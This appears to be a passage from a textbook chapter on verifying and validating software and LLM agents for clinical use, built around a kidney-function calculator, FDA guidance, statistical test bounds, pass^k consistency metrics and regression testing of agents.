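When every test of the kidney calculator passes, its developer knows that this version of the code met the suite's expectations on the tested inputs in the test environment. If any of these four changes, the result no longer applies. A colleague who edits a line creates a new version. A 5% tolerance is a looser expectation than a 0.5% tolerance. The inputs are a few dozen patients out of hundreds of millions of possible patients. The environment includes the clock, the contents of any database, the version of every library and the computer's regional settings. A program that reads "1,2" as 1.2 on a German laptop may read it as 12 on an American server.

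In practice, many software failures come from defects introduced in new versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports these figures and warns that a test run that finds no errors may only mean that the testing was superficial.

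A developer can get a stronger guarantee by testing every possible input, proving a property of the code, or testing a random sample of real requests.

### Testing every input

Exhaustive testing works for very small tools. The pneumonia score CURB-65 adds up five yes-or-no items, so a developer can check all 32 combinations against a table. Even this check would have missed the error that Krohn-Grimberghe found in the score, because it was in the step that turns a blood measurement into a yes or no.

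The kidney calculator is about as large as a tool can be if every possible input is to be tested. With ages in whole years from 18 to 120, two sexes, weights from 30 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 and creatinine from 0.3 to 25 mg/dL in steps of 0.01, there are 103 × 2 × 1,701 × 2,471 inputs, or about 866 million. A computer that checks a million per second would finish in under 15 minutes. The developer still needs the right answer for each input, which in practice means a second program written from a separate source. If the calculator accepts numbers with more decimals, there are soon more inputs than any computer could check. A tool that searches a database or accepts free text has no practical limit on its number of possible inputs.

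### Proving a property

A proof can cover every input without running the code. For example, the kidney calculator should always return a positive clearance. Within its input limits, 140 minus the age is at least 20, and weight, creatinine and both sex factors are positive. The result is therefore always positive, and testing this property would add nothing. Program verifiers apply the same kind of reasoning to source code.

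This proof would also succeed for a calculator that used 0.58 instead of 0.85 for women, because its results are positive too. To catch that error, the developer has to write the full formula into the specification, the formal statement that the code must satisfy. If the developer repeats the 0.58 there, the proof will still succeed even though the calculator is wrong.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for whole agents. Some of the methods it covers give guarantees. Model checking searches every state that a formal model of the agent can reach. Static analysis inspects a program or workflow without running it. Theorem proving derives the required property step by step from the code. In one of the studies, a static checker called AgentProof examined 18 agent workflows. It found structural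 defects in 27% of them, and 55% broke a rule about human approval. It took less than a second even for workflows with 5,000 steps and tools.

Static checks of this kind need a finite workflow that exists before the agent runs. They would suit the fixed dosing workflow for Mrs K, but not an agent that chooses each call after reading the previous result. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and exhaustive model checking of much longer tasks is not yet feasible. Checks during use can be used with an agent that plans as it goes, but they guarantee only the next action or a short sequence of actions.

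Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. People state safety rules in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formal language. On a benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but a checker that works from a wrong translation can still report no violations for an unsafe plan.

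The review rates seven of nine main claims in the field, including the translation figures, at the lowest of four levels of certainty. It also missed some relevant studies. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed on 11 eligible studies that the review had not included, ten of which had existed at the time of the original search. Its claims that no existing system does something are therefore less reliable than its descriptions of the systems it examined.

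A proof about an agent holds only if the specification captures what people need and the formal model matches the real tools, database and software. Someone has to check those conditions by other means.

### Verification and validation

The FDA distinguishes software verification from validation. Verification provides objective evidence that the output of each development stage meets that stage's requirements. Validation confirms that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses", and that the software can consistently fulfil its requirements. The FDA counts testing as verification, along with code inspections and other analyses. Testing supports a later conclusion that the software is valid, but is usually not enough to establish it.

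The kidney calculator could pass verification and fail validation. Its unit tests can show that it implements the Cockcroft-Gault formula, but not that anyone should use the formula for dosing, for which the National Kidney Foundation recommends newer equations. Similarly, a calculator without an argument for the sample's date may exactly meet a specification that is inadequate for a ward where patients' kidneys can fail within days.

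The agent is meant to answer questions that clinicians ask in their own words. Validation therefore has to start with those questions and realistic notes, and end with the answer the clinician reads. The word "consistently" in the FDA's definition matters more here than for a calculator, because a model that gives one good answer may not give another. The agency expects manufacturers to test in simulated use and often at the user's site. It also holds them responsible for any software they buy for a device. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a medical agent would be responsible for the model and MCP servers it relies on, even if other companies run them.

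The guidance predates LLMs by two decades, but its definitions are still current. In September 2025, the FDA published guidance on software for production and quality systems, which supplements the older text and replaces only one section of it. Whether a particular hospital agent counts as a medical device is a separate legal question, but the FDA notes that the principles can apply to any software.

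### Sampling real requests

When a tool has too many possible inputs to test them all and no complete specification to prove it correct against, a developer can test it on requests drawn at random from real use. The FDA calls this statistical testing. It relies on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs.

Suppose the calculator returns a wrong result for an unknown share p of requests. One randomly drawn request passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a clean sample becomes surprising, set that probability to 5%:

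(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

| Random requests, all correct | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 samples of 300 would contain no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

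Passing tests put an upper limit on the tool's failure rate only if the test requests resemble future ones, are independent, and have known right answers. A sample from a ward for elderly patients supports no claim about a maternity ward, and fifty requests about one patient provide much less evidence than one request about each of fifty patients. Tests that a developer picked by hand give no such limit, however many there are. A property-based testing library does generate inputs at random, but from a distribution that the library and the developer chose. A clean run therefore limits how often the tested rule fails for artificial patients generated that way, but not for the hospital's patients.

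Random sampling is also poor at finding faults in rare cases. If the calculator is wrong only for patients over 100, and they account for one request in a thousand, a sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of including none of them. A boundary test at age 101 would find the fault, so a developer needs both random and boundary tests.

If one of the 300 results is wrong, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the bug and runs the same 300 requests again, a clean result would not restore the 1% limit. The developer has to test the new version on a fresh sample, because they changed the code specifically to pass one of the original requests.

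### Repeating one input

The kidney calculator is deterministic, so running it 300 times with Mrs K's values provides no more evidence than running it once.

Repeating a request to the model does provide information, because the model can respond differently each time. If it handles the clinician's sentence about Mrs K correctly in all 300 independent runs, its failure rate on that sentence is below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the model, prompt and settings stay the same. This result does not extend to a version that gives her weight in pounds. To estimate how often the agent fails in general, a team needs many different requests, with a few repeats of each to show which ones the agent handles unreliably.

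### From a correct tool to a correct answer

A limit on the tool's failure rate is not a limit on the agent's. Suppose the model chooses the right tool with probability 0.97. If it does, it fills in the arguments correctly with probability 0.95. Given the right arguments, the tool returns the right result with probability 0.999, and given that result, the model reports it correctly with probability 0.96. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that all four steps succeed is:

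0.97 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.96 = 0.884

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities is valid even when the steps are dependent, provided each probability is measured given that the earlier steps succeeded. A tool's success rate on its own unit tests may differ from its success rate on the arguments that the model sends.

The table shows the effect of changing one of the four numbers. The last column assumes ten requests that succeed or fail independently.

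| | One request | All of ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers above | 88.4% | 29.1% |
| Perfect tool | 88.5% | 29.4% |
| Arguments correct 99% of the time | 92.1% | 43.9% |
| Tool correct only 91.6% of the time | 81.0% | 12.2% |

Perfecting a tool that is already 99.9% correct gains a tenth of a percentage point. The last row uses the rate that Jin and colleagues found for calculators written by GPT-4. Bringing such a tool up to 99.9% gains more than seven points. Testing is therefore very valuable until the tool is better than the steps around it.

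Real requests are rarely independent, so the 29.1% can be far off in either direction. If the agent always misreads one type of note and a patient's ten requests all use the same note, the requests succeed or fail together. If every series behaved this way, all ten requests would succeed in 88.4% of series. At the other extreme, failures could be spread so evenly that every series of ten contains at least one. The success rate for single requests is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing whole series.

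Recovery raises the success rate, but only when a check can detect the error. If a range check catches half of the wrong arguments and the model corrects them all, the second probability rises from 0.95 to 0.975 and the product rises to 90.7%.

The final success rate can also be higher than the chance that every step was correct, because a run can make an error and still reach the right answer by luck. If the model misreads Mrs K's age as 73, her clearance comes out as 39.5, which is still between 30 and 45, so the dosing table gives the right dose. A test that checks only the dose counts this run as a success, but the same misreading could change the dose of a patient closer to a cutoff.

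### Running the whole agent many times

Because of dependence, recovery and luck, nobody can reliably calculate an agent's success rate from its parts. An end-to-end evaluation measures it directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the original version of the customer-service benchmark described earlier, introduced a widely copied way of doing this. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

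Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Suppose the kidney agent answers the question about Mrs K correctly in 6 of 8 runs. For k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six correct runs and 70 ways to choose four of all eight, so the estimate is 15 ÷ 70, or 21.4%.

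An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same example it is 100%, because any four runs include at least one of the six successes. It suits tasks such as programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a clinician who receives four different clearances has no such way to tell which is right.

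GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give much more recent figures. They wrote 507 tasks for shops, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm, and ran each task 20 times with 18 models. Here are five of them:

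| Model | Average success | Passed in all 20 runs | Passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of tasks | 79.1% of tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% |

The third column is the share of tasks with 20 successes out of 20, which is what τ-bench's formula gives when k equals n. Most of the paper's pass^20 figures are higher, such as 30.6% for GPT-5.4, because Li and colleagues used (c ÷ n)^k instead, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36% rather than zero. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, equals the share in the third column, so they may have calculated it differently from the others.

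Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 5 is reliable on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is far more consistent. It failed 147 tasks in every run, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Consistent failures may be easier for a hospital to manage, because they show up the first time somebody tests the request, and the hospital can send such requests to a person. A single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem if a request fails only once in 20 runs.

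The results also show that raising an average single-run success rate to the power of the number of runs can badly underestimate repeated success. If every run of every task had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, Claude Opus 5 would pass a task 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time. It did so on almost half of the tasks, because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that even for one task, pass^k equals the single-run rate to the power k only if the runs are independent, and that they often are not.

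Differences between tasks also limit what repetition can achieve. With M tasks and N runs of each, Li and colleagues give the variance of the average success rate as:

variance = (variance between tasks + average of θ(1 − θ) ÷ N) ÷ M

Here θ is the chance of success on a particular task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. For Claude Opus 5, the standard error across tasks is 1.9 percentage points. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would give 0.5 points, which is too small by a factor of about four.

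End-to-end scoring also finds failures that don't show in the agent's messages. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after at least one call that changed a record. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Comparing the database with the correct one revealed these failures, and in 43% of all failed runs it revealed changes that nobody had asked for.

The scores have limits too. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the correct final state while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Li and colleagues' simulated customers always cooperate and are never made to misremember a fact, so real users may be harder to serve. Repeated runs are comparable only if the test resets everything between them, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attaches this condition to both pass^k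 and pass@k. If the first run's order for Mrs K's drug stays in the database, the second run is a different task.

Repeating the runs can't show whether the tasks were the right ones to test. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of whether an agent's tests are sufficient, comparable to code coverage or mutation scores for ordinary programs.

### Retesting after a change

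An end-to-end result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and surrounding code. The FDA requires developers to re-establish the validity of software after even a small change, partly through regression testing, in which they rerun tests that passed before and compare the results. Any difference in a calculator's results is a warning, but an agent's answers can vary between runs when nothing has changed, so its developers have to compare success rates instead.

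In an example from Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), all the unit tests pass after an update, but the agent starts a web search whenever a user says "Hello". The unit tests cannot detect this because they replace the model with a mock. The article recommends keeping a list of typical requests and the tools each should trigger, and sending each request to the live agent eight times every night. A test passes if the share of correct runs reaches a threshold such as 85%, which requires at least seven correct runs out of eight.

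Eight runs give only a rough check. An agent that chooses the right tool 70% of the time would pass about one night in four, while an agent that is right 95% of the time would fail about one night in 17. Even eight correct runs out of eight are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The test is good at catching a sudden collapse, such as an agent that starts running a search in response to every greeting, but it can easily miss a moderate decline.

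Even a few hundred requests may be too few to detect a small decline in accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 180 of 200 requests correctly before an update and 172 of a different 200 afterwards. The rate fell from 90% to 86%, but the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain the drop. Testing both versions on the same requests usually gives a clearer answer, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

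Running hundreds of tasks after every change is expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset, using ten benchmarks and the recorded results of 12 to 101 agents on each. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as type and length, then takes tasks from each category in turn. On a benchmark of 500 software problems, it selected 100 tasks that estimated one agent's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This example is favourable, since a random sample of 100 would have a standard error of about 4 points, and no method was best on every benchmark.

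A different method was better for finding failures. A language model rated each task's difficulty in advance, and the agent then ran the tasks rated hardest. It failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. Such a sample suits a team that wants to find bugs, but its 47% success rate is far below the agent's true rate of about 73%. Asgari and colleagues therefore treat estimating performance and finding failures as separate goals.

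Some teams use test results to decide automatically whether to release a new version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes such a system for a marketing assistant and reports 38 evaluations over more than 20 internal releases. The system measures task success, memory of earlier conversation, speed, safety and the share of answers that cite evidence when they should. If every measure reaches its threshold, the release goes ahead. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, the system rejects the release. It sends any other release to a person.

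The system rejected two versions, both because too few answers cited evidence. Without that measure, it would have released both. This suggests that an agent can keep completing tasks while citing evidence less often, and that a success rate alone would not reveal the change. The study does not show how many bad versions the system let through, because Maiorano judged the two rejections by the system's own measures. The threshold for task success was also only 80%, although versions normally scored 92–95% before the study, so an update that tripled the failure rate from 6% to 18% would have passed.

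When a result gets worse, the team has to find out which change caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the model, prompts, tools, memory, checks and recovery rules for every run. Companies that host models can update them without notice, so a hospital should use a fixed version where the provider offers one.
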